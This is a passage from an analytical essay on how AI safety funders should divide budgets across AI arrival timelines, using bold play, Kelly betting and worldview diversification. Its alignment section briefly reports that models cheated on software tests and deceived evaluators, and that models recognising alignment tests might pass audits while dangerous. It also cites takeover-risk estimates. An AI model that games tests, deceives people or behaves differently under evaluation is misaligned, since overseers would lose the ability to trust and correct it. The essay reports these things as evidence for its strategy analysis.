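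To prove that bold play is optimal, it is enough to check single departures from it. Let V(x) be the chance of success under bold play with x units. If the gambler stakes some other amount y once and then returns to bold play, the chance becomes pV(x + y) + qV(x − y). Dubins and Savage showed that this never exceeds V(x) when p is at most one half, so a longer series of departures can't help either.

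Good odds reverse the advice and favor small bets. With a coin that wins 60% of the time, staking all 50 units succeeds 60% of the time, while betting one unit at a time almost never fails. But small bets take many rounds, and Thorp's gambler with the ten-round deadline had to bet everything each time, however good the odds were.

Even in an unfavourable game, the best first stake may be small. A roulette player with 62.5 units who needs 100 would stake 37.5 under bold play. Siegrist describes an equally good strategy, in which the player stakes 12.5 first and risks everything only after falling to 50. Both strategies succeed 59% of the time.

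Schweinsberg (2004) explains in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* that a limit on stakes can make bold play a mistake. Suppose the limit is 30 and a player with 49 units needs 100. If the player stakes 30 and loses, three wins lead from 19 to 38, 68 and 98, just short of the target. If the player stakes 29 and loses, three wins lead from 20 to 40, 70 and 100. When wins are rare enough, the smaller stake is better. Bold play can also be a mistake if the chance of winning depends on how much the gambler has. Safety funders face both complications, since they can hire only so many people at once and their odds probably improve as the field grows. But bold play remains best if the target rises with every bet, and the preparedness that AI requires might similarly rise as AI improves.

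### When effort must reach a minimum

Safety work differs from roulette because most projects improve humanity's chances at least slightly. But safety work may have to reach a fixed target, and that alone can make spreading the money a mistake.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI arrives early and a 40% chance that it arrives late. Civilisation survives only if people have spent some minimum amount on safety work for the period in which AI arrives. The table gives the chance of survival for three ways of dividing the budget.

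| Minimum, as a share of the budget | 60% early, 40% late | Half on each | Everything on early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 45% | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| 55% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

If the minimum share is 70%, Kelly's 60/40 split never succeeds. Putting everything on early arrival succeeds 60% of the time, and no other plan does better. It therefore has the lowest chance of catastrophe, even though it looks reckless.

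A funder won't know the minimum exactly, and that uncertainty is often a reason to split the budget after all. Suppose the minimum could lie anywhere from a tenth of the budget to the whole budget, with equal probability for each doubling, as in Cotton-Barratt's argument for logarithmic returns. The 60/40 split then gives a 71% chance of survival, compared with 60% for full concentration. But if the range runs from half the budget to fifty times it, the split gives 2.4% and full concentration gives 9%. Concentration is best when the budget barely covers the cheapest plausible solution, which is close to what pessimists mean when they call failure the default.

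### Does alignment have a threshold?

Alignment would have a threshold like the one in the table only if several things were true. Partly aligned AI would have to be about as dangerous as AI that isn't aligned at all. People would have to get only one attempt, because nobody could correct a failure afterwards. Work for one window would have to be of little use in the other. The minimum would also have to be too high for a divided budget but not for an undivided one, since it makes no difference how the funder divides the budget if even the whole of it falls short.

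The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism, has argued by analogy with computer security that modest effort may achieve almost nothing. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) is an imagined conversation about a company that builds drones to buy and sell goods and plans to think about security later. A security expert explains that security can't be added afterwards, because every part an attacker can reach has to be robust. Ordinary testing finds the faults that ordinary users run into, but an attacker will look for others. The expert expects a secure version to take at least two years or 50% longer to develop, whichever is less.

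The expert measures the company's chances in odds. Good advice might improve them fivefold, from 1,000,000 to 1 against to 200,000 to 1 against, but the chance of success would still round to zero. For a project that starts at 15%, hard work might raise the chance to 30% or even 80%. The chance of success follows a logistic curve, S-shaped like the one in Cook and Corlouer's spending model. Doubling the odds adds about 1 percentage point to a 1% chance, 11 points to a 15% chance, 17 points to a 50% chance and 5 points to a 90% chance.

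On such a curve, the best window to work on can depend on the size of the budget. Suppose civilisation has a 1% chance of surviving early arrival and a 15% chance of surviving late arrival, and each unit of effort doubles the odds of survival in one window. If early arrival has a 60% probability, a single unit adds 0.6 percentage points to the overall chance of survival when spent on early arrival and 4.4 when spent on late arrival. A funder with ten units, however, should put at least nine on early arrival, because that is enough to move the chance of surviving early arrival up the steep part of the curve.

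The analogy with security has limits. A lock that an expert can pick still stops most thieves, and a safety measure that catches half of an AI system's attempts to cause harm may be worth a lot. Researchers who work on current models mostly describe risk as falling gradually with effort. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated the risk of an AI takeover at several levels of effort and political will, from 7% under the most ambitious plan to 75% when almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) quotes his view that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". These estimates are one researcher's judgements, but someone who believed in a sharp threshold wouldn't give such numbers.

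Developers have also had more than one attempt at alignment so far. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, recalls that early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning showed worrying behaviour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on software tests, o1 often deceived people in evaluations, and o3 told many lies. These failures were visible and did not end in catastrophe, and Leike thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable. Anthropic has described a plan that depends on being able to retry. Its researchers would audit a model during training, look for the cause of any misalignment they found, then rewind the training and try again.

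A second chance helps only if somebody notices the failure. Girit and colleagues found that recent models are better at recognising alignment tests, so a dangerous one might pass its audits. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) considers most current language models fairly well aligned but expects the hard part to come with more capable ones. Everyone's evidence comes from models too weak to take over, so it counts strongly against a threshold for today's systems but only weakly against one for their successors.

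In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky (2023) challenges the premise that failure is the default. He describes how people might avoid catastrophe even with little preparation, though he grants that many readers will find his picture vague and wishful. If he is right that partial efforts have a fair chance of being enough, the funder is already on the part of the curve where spreading money makes sense.

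Thresholds are much more plausible for individual projects. A monitoring tool may be useless until engineers finish it, and a team of two may be too small to run a serious evaluation. A funder can deal with this by fully funding fewer projects, and those projects don't all have to be in the same window.

### Dignity and outs

In an essay published on April Fools' Day 2022, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that people stop expecting to save the world and try to help humanity "die with dignity". Most of the essay seems to have been serious. Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so a project that doubles the odds earns one point, whether it raises the chance from one in a million to two in a million or from 33% to 50%. He hoped that a realistic goal would keep people motivated without tempting them to believe in plans that couldn't work.

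Scoring plans by log-odds doesn't change which one is best, because log-odds always rise with the chance of survival. But a funder must work out the overall chance of survival before converting it to log-odds. Averaging the points across windows instead gives a different answer. In the example with survival chances of 1% and 15%, doubling the early odds adds an average of 0.6 points and doubling the late odds adds 0.4, even though the late work raises the chance that civilisation survives by more than seven times as much.

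Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, agreed with the aim but found the slogan depressing. He preferred an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A good player who is far behind works out which cards could still win the game, called "outs", and plays as if one of them will come, however unlikely that is, because limiting the damage usually only delays defeat.

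Applied to timelines, the argument favours work on whichever window still offers a chance of avoiding catastrophe. Suppose a funder thinks early arrival is 80% likely but that no amount of work could prevent catastrophe in that case. All the money should then go to preparing for the 20% chance of late arrival. Ordinary expected value gives the same answer, so a funder who has estimated how much work can achieve in each window needs no separate rule about outs, though the phrase may help someone who would otherwise give up.

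The danger is that people will assume too many convenient things at once. If a plan needs three independent pieces of luck, each with a 20% chance, it works only 0.8% of the time. A commenter on Ladish's essay recalled Yudkowsky saying that a person can make such an assumption about once before it becomes a bad idea. Ladish warned against relying on one clever scheme, and thought that playing to outs might mostly mean looking for them. But he thought it reasonable to work on one necessary part of a plan even when the other parts seem unlikely to come together in time.

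*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends combining measures so that a plan still works when some of them fail. With the same three 20% chances, a plan that needs only one success works 49% of the time. Google's safety plan has a little of this breadth, because it includes measures to keep a model from pursuing harmful aims and others to contain the damage if those fail. Poor odds are therefore no reason to narrow the search to one idea, unless the funder can afford only one.

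Other commenters thought the card game analogy was misleading because players know what is in their deck, while nobody knows all of humanity's outs. Someone who plays for the few outs they can think of may ruin others without noticing. One commenter doubted that the approach would work for a hundred people without shared leadership, because they might easily get in one another's way.

### The possibility that the pessimist is wrong

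One of a losing player's outs may be that the position is better than it looks. A commenter on Ladish's essay argued that such a player should usually make ordinary good moves rather than desperate ones. A defender of Kelly-style caution later applied the same reasoning to AI, arguing that if the pessimists are right, humanity will probably lose whatever they do, so the best hope is that they are mistaken. If they are, nobody should want them to take large risks on their own initiative.

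An example with invented numbers shows how strong this reply can be. Suppose a pessimist is 95% sure that civilisation has a 0.1% chance of survival, and gives the other 5% to a more hopeful view that puts the chance at 60%. The overall chance of survival is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 3.1%. About 97% of that figure comes from the possibility that the pessimist is wrong.

Suppose a drastic plan would raise the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.3% if the pessimist is right, but lower it from 60% to 50% otherwise. Weighted by the probability of each case, the plan adds 0.19 percentage points in the first and subtracts 0.5 in the second, so it makes survival less likely overall. It would be worth considering only if it lowered the chance of survival on the hopeful view by less than 3.8 points.

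The reply fails for someone who is almost certain of doom. At 99.9% confidence, the same plan adds 0.2 points and subtracts 0.01. But hardly anyone can justify that much confidence when Greenblatt, Leike and Karnofsky all see a reasonable chance of success. The reply also doesn't apply to every bold plan. Moving research money to a neglected approach, for example, may help a great deal if the pessimist is right and do little harm if the pessimist is wrong.

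### Bold research and harmful action

The mafia's debtor stakes only his own money, and a funder that concentrates its research budget on one window does nearly the same. If AI arrives in another window, civilisation is less prepared than it could have been, which is a serious harm. But the funder hasn't attacked anyone or made other people's work harder. Sabotage, threats and deception do both, and neither the roulette theorem nor the threshold example gives any reason to attempt them. Research that makes AI more capable also needs caution, because its results can spread beyond the funder's control.

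A commenter on Ladish's essay pointed out that it is also much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves alignment. The commenter expected most readers to respond sensibly but worried that a few who didn't could be enough to cause harm. If 20 groups independently consider the same harmful plan, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 64%. A group that is alone in favouring a drastic step should treat the others' refusal as evidence against it.

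Ladish replied that most violent or extreme plans are very unlikely to work and that people drawn to them tend to carry them out badly, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. He was more worried that pessimism would stop people looking for good plans, and mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing that every plan would fail. Both dangers are real, but poor execution doesn't make extreme plans harmless, since Aum Shinrikyo's attack still killed people.

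Bold aims don't require such methods. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI expected to prioritise policy and public communication over research, and said that it generally considered candour a good default. It was making a large bet on one approach, but openly. The article *Pausing AI developments isn’t enough* called for governments to be ready to use force against data centres that broke an international ban. In a discussion of the article, a commenter who supported treaties with real enforcement drew a similar distinction, adding that this didn't excuse other ideas that merely sounded as extreme. Enforcing such a treaty could itself start a war, a risk its supporters still have to weigh. But governments can debate a treaty, change it or refuse to sign it, a chance nobody gets when a private group acts alone.

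## Whose forecast and whose budget: one donor or the whole field

To use the Kelly formula, a bettor has to know the odds. Forecasts of AI's arrival differ by decades, so optimists and pessimists can't all be right. Bettors in a market can partly guard against their own mistakes by comparing their estimates with the price. Funders of AI safety work can compare their forecasts with those of other informed people. They also share the problem with other funders, which affects how much caution each one needs.

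### Half Kelly as a compromise between two forecasts

In a prediction market, a share costs q dollars and pays $1 if some event happens, so q is the market's probability for that event. Under the Kelly rule, a trader who gives the event a higher probability p stakes

f = (p − q)/(1 − q)

of the bankroll. A more cautious trader stakes only a fraction c of this. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, showed that the cautious trader bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor who holds the belief

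p′ = c × p + (1 − c) × q.

Subtracting q from both sides of p′ = cp + (1 − c)q gives p′ − q = c(p − q), so the full Kelly stake on p′ is c times the full Kelly stake on p. Suppose a trader thinks an event is 60% likely and the price is 40 cents. Full Kelly is 0.2/0.6, or a third of the bankroll, and half Kelly is a sixth. A trader who thought the event was 50% likely, halfway between the first trader's estimate and the price, would also stake a sixth at full Kelly.

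The fraction c measures how far the trader trusts their own estimate. If that estimate rests on the equivalent of t independent observations and the market's on t′, Beygelzimer and colleagues set c at t/(t + t′). A trader with 10 observations facing a market with 30 should bet a quarter of the Kelly stake. The fraction should be zero against perfectly rational opponents, because the price would already reflect everything the trader knows.

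The same is true with more than two outcomes if the odds are fair. Holding a dollar in cash at the racetrack is then equivalent to spreading it over all the horses in proportion to the market's probabilities. A bettor who keeps half the bankroll in cash has in effect bet that half according to the market's forecast.

A safety funder can apply fractional Kelly by spending its whole budget according to a blend of two forecasts, which is equivalent to half Kelly in a fair market. Halving every grant and leaving the rest unspent would only lower preparedness.

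### Mixing timelines

As an invented example, suppose a funder puts the chances of early, middle and late arrival at 60%, 30% and 10%, while equally well-informed people put them at 20%, 30% and 50%. The average of the two forecasts is 40%, 30% and 30%. If returns are logarithmic and the stakes are equal, the budget should be split in proportion to the true probabilities. The table shows the share of the budget that each plan in effect wastes under these assumptions.

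| Budget follows | If the funder is right | If the others are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The funder's forecast | 0% | 44% |
| An equal mix | 12% | 11% |
| The others' forecast | 39% | 0% |

The mix costs the funder an eighth of the budget if its own forecast was right, and saves a third if that forecast was wrong. A plan that gives half its weight to a forecast gives every window at least half the money that forecast calls for, so the plan can't waste more than half the budget if the forecast is right.

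In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues for something similar. He says that someone with a narrow forecast has to believe that their epistemic peers, people as well informed and careful as they are, hardly ever see things more clearly than they do, even though peers by definition do so half the time. He thinks a mix of the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil would be a reasonable choice. Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, then had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. By the time Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later and Erdil's earlier.

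Combining forecasts takes some care. Ten forecasters who have all read the same METR report don't have ten independent opinions, and people who defer to one another can count the same opinion twice. One forecaster who replied to Ord usually publishes numbers close to their own view, to avoid a cascade in which everybody defers to everybody else, but holds a slightly wider distribution after taking other people's views into account. It seems right to publish the forecast made before that adjustment and to base spending on the adjusted one.

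The same reasoning applies to a funder who maximises expected value instead of avoiding ruin, because that funder also needs the best available probabilities. If peers' opinions are evidence, the blend is a better forecast than the funder's own. With stakes of 3, 2 and 1 for the three windows, the expected-value split is 72/24/4 under the funder's own forecast and 57/29/14 under the blend.

### Which way to be wrong

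Metel (2017) notes in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* that bettors who treat their probability estimates as true in the Kelly formula bet too much, taking more risk for lower returns. Errors in the estimates don't cancel out, partly because a bettor acts only when the estimate looks better than the price, which happens more often with overestimates.

Betting twice the Kelly stake eliminates all growth, while betting half of it reduces growth by only a quarter. A bettor who overestimates the edge by a factor of three loses money steadily, while one who underestimates it by the same factor still gets 56% of the maximum growth. *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) recommends a fractional stake because betting too much reduces growth more than betting too little. In its example, a bettor who believes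 a coin wins 52% of the time bets two thirds of the Kelly stake. If the coin wins only 51% of the time, that bet still yields 89% of the best possible growth.

A safety funder who spends the whole budget can't overbet on one window without underbetting on another, so the asymmetry takes a different form. Suppose the true chances of early and late arrival are 70% and 30%, and returns are logarithmic. A funder whose estimate for early arrival is 25 points too high splits the budget 95/5 and wastes 28% of it. A funder whose estimate is 25 points too low splits it 45/55 and wastes 12%. Nearly all the harm from the 95/5 split comes from the late window, which gets only 5% of the budget.

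### A fair share for every hypothesis

The growth theorems apply only over many rounds, but AI arrives once. Scott Garrabrant, who researches the theory of rational agents, has offered a different argument for Kelly betting, based on fairness, that applies even to a single round.

Suppose someone has $100 to bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Garrabrant treats the bettor's two possible futures as two people who split the money in proportion to how likely each is to exist, so the one who will see heads owns $60 and the one who will see tails owns $40. Each bets everything on the outcome they will see. The $40 on tails cancels $40 of the $60 on heads, leaving $20 on heads, which is the 20% Kelly stake. Someone who maximises expected money would bet all $100 on heads, which in Garrabrant's terms means seizing the $40 from its rightful owner for the greater good.

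An advantage of the rule is that two foundations following it could merge without changing their combined bets. Suppose a second bettor with $100 thinks the same coin has a 90% chance of tails, and so stakes $80 on tails. Together the two have staked a net $60 on tails. A third bettor with $200, who thinks the other two equally likely to be right, gives tails 65% and also stakes $60 on it. If everyone instead staked all their money on the side they thought likelier, the first two bets would cancel out, while the third bettor would put $200 on tails.

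For a safety funder, the fair shares are the probabilities of the arrival windows, so a forecast of 30/40/30 gives a budget split of 30/40/30, the same as Kelly's. No window gets a share larger than its probability, however high its stakes. A hypothesis with a 1% chance of being true and stakes a million times as high as the alternative's gets 1% of the budget under proportional shares, but almost all of it under expected value with logarithmic returns. Many people will welcome that limit, and it is sensible if they don't trust the figure of a million.

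The version with two owners works only when the market offers both sides of the bet at the same odds. Otherwise betting on both sides wastes money, and the possible selves have to bargain. Garrabrant uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains, each raised to the power of that party's probability. Maximising that product is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of the gains. But the chosen agreement depends on what each party gets if they fail to agree, and Garrabrant says he doesn't know where those zero points come from.

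The split in the three-window example depends on the choice of zero point. When one unit of preparedness already existed in every window, maximising the logarithm of total preparedness gave 45/55/0. If the parties instead bargain only over what the funder's grants add, the split is 30/40/30 again. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* rebuilds the theory step by step and finds many open questions in it.

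The main objection is that fairness between hypotheses has no value in itself. Sharing a cake fairly benefits everyone who gets a slice, but only one arrival window will turn out to be real, so the "owners" of the other shares will never exist. With stakes of 3, 2 and 1, the fair split raised the chance of catastrophe by about 0.23 percentage points compared with the best split. Everyone who lives through the arrival of AI bears that extra risk without anyone benefiting from it.

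Garrabrant's better reasons are practical. People who maximise expected value can talk themselves into betting everything on one calculation, and a rule that reserves something for each hypothesis limits the damage if the calculation is wrong. An organisation with such a rule also doesn't have to fight over which view holds the majority. One critic accepted these rules as institutional tools, since incentives and limited information may call for second-best solutions, but denied that they describe what anyone should want. That seems right. A foundation whose staff can't agree on timelines may do well to give each camp a budget, as long as it remembers that it adopted the rule to make better decisions.

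### Worldview diversification

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, already divides its money between competing worldviews. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification (2016)* explained the policy. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as helping the global poor, protecting farm animals or preventing global catastrophes. The foundation gives substantial, though not necessarily equal, amounts to each worldview it finds plausible.

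Karnofsky's first argument for dividing the foundation's money among worldviews was diminishing returns. He guessed that in some areas, ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much. At that rate, if there are ten worldviews and one is five times as good as each of the others, giving each a tenth of the money yields 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while giving everything to the best yields 5 × 2 = 10. He didn't argue from ruin. He wanted the foundation to be risk-neutral, since failing to do any good has no special consequence comparable to an investor's bankruptcy.

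If returns follow a power law that fits Karnofsky's guess, the curvature is about 0.70, close to the 0.69 that follows from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Both plans then yield less than the optimal split, which gives the best worldview 53% of the money and each of the others 5%, for a total of 15.7 units. Maximizing expected value therefore means diversifying here, though unevenly, even without any appeal to fairness.

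Karnofsky's second argument resembles Garrabrant's. In it, people with different values must agree on how to use money before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up with far more than the others will fund everyone's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns. By Karnofsky's rough numbers, the rich person would lose only half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, and the others would gain far more.

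Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the current statement of the policy, relies most on a third argument. Some moral views may have no common scale. Nobody could then calculate which view deserves the money, so the foundation divides it according to how credible it finds each one. The statement acknowledges that this does not maximise impact by any single standard, and repeats that there is "no philanthropic equivalent to going bankrupt". The FTX Future Fund did lose its money, but because of its owner's conduct rather than failed grants.

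Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects that if the sides negotiate over the money, the result depends on arbitrary things such as who bargains hardest. He suspects a funder would often do better to work out how much it values each outcome and then aim for the highest total value. In the three-window example, with fixed shares of 30/40/30, stakes of 3, 2 and 1, and logarithmic returns, the last dollar spent on early arrival does three times as much good as the last dollar spent on late arrival. Moving money from late to early would therefore help until the last dollar did equal good in both.

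Sempere's criticism is stronger for arrival windows than for worldviews. People who value animals and people who don't may have no common scale, but a funder who wants civilisation to survive wants that in both 2028 and 2040. The disagreement about timelines is mostly factual, so it can be expressed in probabilities. At Coefficient Giving, work for early arrival and work for late arrival also belong mainly to the same worldview, the one concerned with global catastrophes, so the policy doesn't determine how to divide money between them.

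### What a small donor should do

The analysis so far has assumed a single funder. A real donor adds money to a field that others already fund, and the field's total is the bankroll that matters for civilisation. A donor who supplies 0.1% of the field's money could stake a whole year's giving on an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning, and the field would have staked only 0.1% of its money, far below the 2% allowed by the Kelly criterion.

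The same reasoning applies to arrival windows. Suppose the best division of the field's money is 45/40/15 and returns are logarithmic, but the field now spends 60/30/10. The value of the next dollar in each window is then proportional to that window's best share divided by its current share.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best share | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| Present share | 60% | 30% | 10% |
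| Relative value of the next dollar | 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.50 |

A donor with 0.1% of the field's money should give all of it to the late window. The gift raises the late share only from 10% to about 10.1% and lowers the value of a further dollar there by 1%, so returns are nearly linear for this donor. Splitting the gift 45/40/15, as if it were the whole field's budget, would achieve 27% less. Giving everything to the late window remains best for gifts of up to 1.25% of the field's present spending. Larger donors should split their money between middle and late work, and only those who add more than a third of present spending should fund early work too.

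Problems arise when many donors reason alike. If a hundred donors, each with 0.1% of the field's money, stake everything on the same coin with a 51% chance of winning, the field has staked 10% of its money, five times the Kelly amount. Betting on a hundred separate coins would be much safer. Similarly, if 300 such donors all notice the gap in the late window and fill it on the same day, the field's split becomes 46/23/31. Late work then has twice its proper share, and a further dollar there is worth a quarter of what it was before they gave.

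Donors can avoid this by giving one after another and checking the totals before each gift. If they must give at the same time, each can pick one window at random, with a 70% chance of the middle window and a 30% chance of the late one, and give everything to it. That spreads the combined money about as well as possible. A donor also needs to know what the big funders plan, because paying for a project that one of them was about to support mainly frees that funder's money for something else.

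People doing the work have even more reason than donors to specialise, since a career is harder to divide than a donation. Suppose an engineer can produce 10 units of early work a year or 2 of late work, and a student can produce 1 or 6. If both split their time equally, together they produce 5.5 units of early work and 4 of late work. If the engineer does only early work and the student only late work, they produce 10 units of early work and 6 of late work. They can specialise this way even if they agree completely on the forecast.

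### Who pays for the work

Manifund, which runs an open grantmaking platform, gives the best recent overview of who these donors are in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Many of the bulletin's figures are estimates.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
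| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M |
| Five smaller funders | $17M | $53M |
| Total | $566M | $1.85B |

Some money appears in two rows because funders also give to one another. Even so, Coefficient Giving is clearly the largest funder, with about 72% of the total in 2025 and 54% in 2026. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

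Concentration by donor differs from concentration by organisation, because separate organisations can share a donor and one organisation can have several. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, to which the investor Jaan Tallinn gave $34 million. But Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it also directed over $200 million from other donors that year, across all its causes. The summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reported that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been in the field for a long time, and that the public's growing interest in AI had not yet brought in many new large donors.

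At this scale, 0.1% of the field's money is about $1.9 million a year, so nearly every individual donor counts as small. By the thresholds in the example, even the five smaller funders in the table, with $4 million to $20 million each, should concentrate on whichever gap is largest. Coefficient Giving has to consider the whole portfolio instead, because its own choices largely determine it.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to give tens of billions of dollars within several years, but that most of it depends on very few advisers. A new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. If dozens of donors take the same advice, they are in effect acting on one forecast. In a prediction market, traders lose money and influence when they bet wrongly. Beygelzimer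 and colleagues proved that wealth moves between Kelly bettors exactly as Bayes' rule would move trust. Grantmaking has no such mechanism. The closest equivalent is that people who bought or earned shares in AI companies early now have much more to give, which shifts influence towards those who expected fast progress.

Small donors who look for gaps also have poor information. Coefficient Giving's public database omits its $160 million grant to Resolution, the startup whose agents formalised a major theorem. That grant is bigger than the combined 2026 giving of the seven smallest funders on Manifund's list, and could by itself change which kind of work is most neglected. Lightcone Commons, which pools several donors' money, aims to hold a funding round every month, which would help donors react to one another. By November 1, it had published no results from its first round.

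### Betting on early arrival, or hedging

Ord recommends that the world hedge against early arrival by putting somewhat more effort into it than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared then. He thinks governments and universities do too little of this. He suspects that people already working on AI safety do too much, and have gone from hedging to betting on early arrival. His evidence is that he sees many more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones, though he admits that he doesn't know the full portfolio.

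The line between a hedge and a bet can be drawn fairly precisely. In the example with probabilities of 30/40/30 and stakes of 3, 2 and 1, a field with logarithmic returns should spend 45% on early arrival. Anything from 30% to 45% is a hedge in Ord's sense, while 70% would be a bet. The line moves with the forecast, so the same spending could have gone from a bet in March, when Ord wrote, to a reasonable hedge by November.

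Others have different impressions of the field. The Coefficient Giving newsletter post with weights of 44/24/19/13 says actual effort may not be far from those figures. A reader of Ord's essay thought the field was hedging badly against early arrival, because many people study problems other than alignment in ways that could help only if timelines are long, and too few try to slow AI down. Another reply argued that most people should focus on short timelines anyway, since such work carries over to longer ones better than the reverse.

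Nobody seems to have counted how much of the community's effort goes to each timeline, though Delaney suggested that the analysis would be interesting. The raw data now exists in Manifund's funding database, which covered $2.8 billion and more than 4,500 grants when *Announcing Trace* introduced it in August 2026, and $3.5 billion by November. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* used the websites of the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025 to assign each to one or two causes, and found that 86% of the $34 million went to AI. The same method could sort organisations by arrival window instead of cause.

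Sorting the work by timeline would be harder, because some grants support both kinds. Astralis pays for AI safety capacity in Asia, including China, which looks like long-timeline work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers a prize of $5 million to $20 million for getting leading AI companies to inspect one another's security, which looks like short-timeline work. But BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made 95 grants to people changing careers, some of whom may be doing useful work within a year while others will need five. An analyst could ask each organisation how much its work would be worth if AI arrived in 2028, 2032 or 2040, and divide its funding accordingly.

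A count of grants would still leave out the safety teams that AI companies employ to test and monitor their next models. If the companies spend a lot on these teams, the field as a whole is weighted more towards short timelines than philanthropists' grants are, and a small donor looking for the largest gap should probably fund work for longer timelines.
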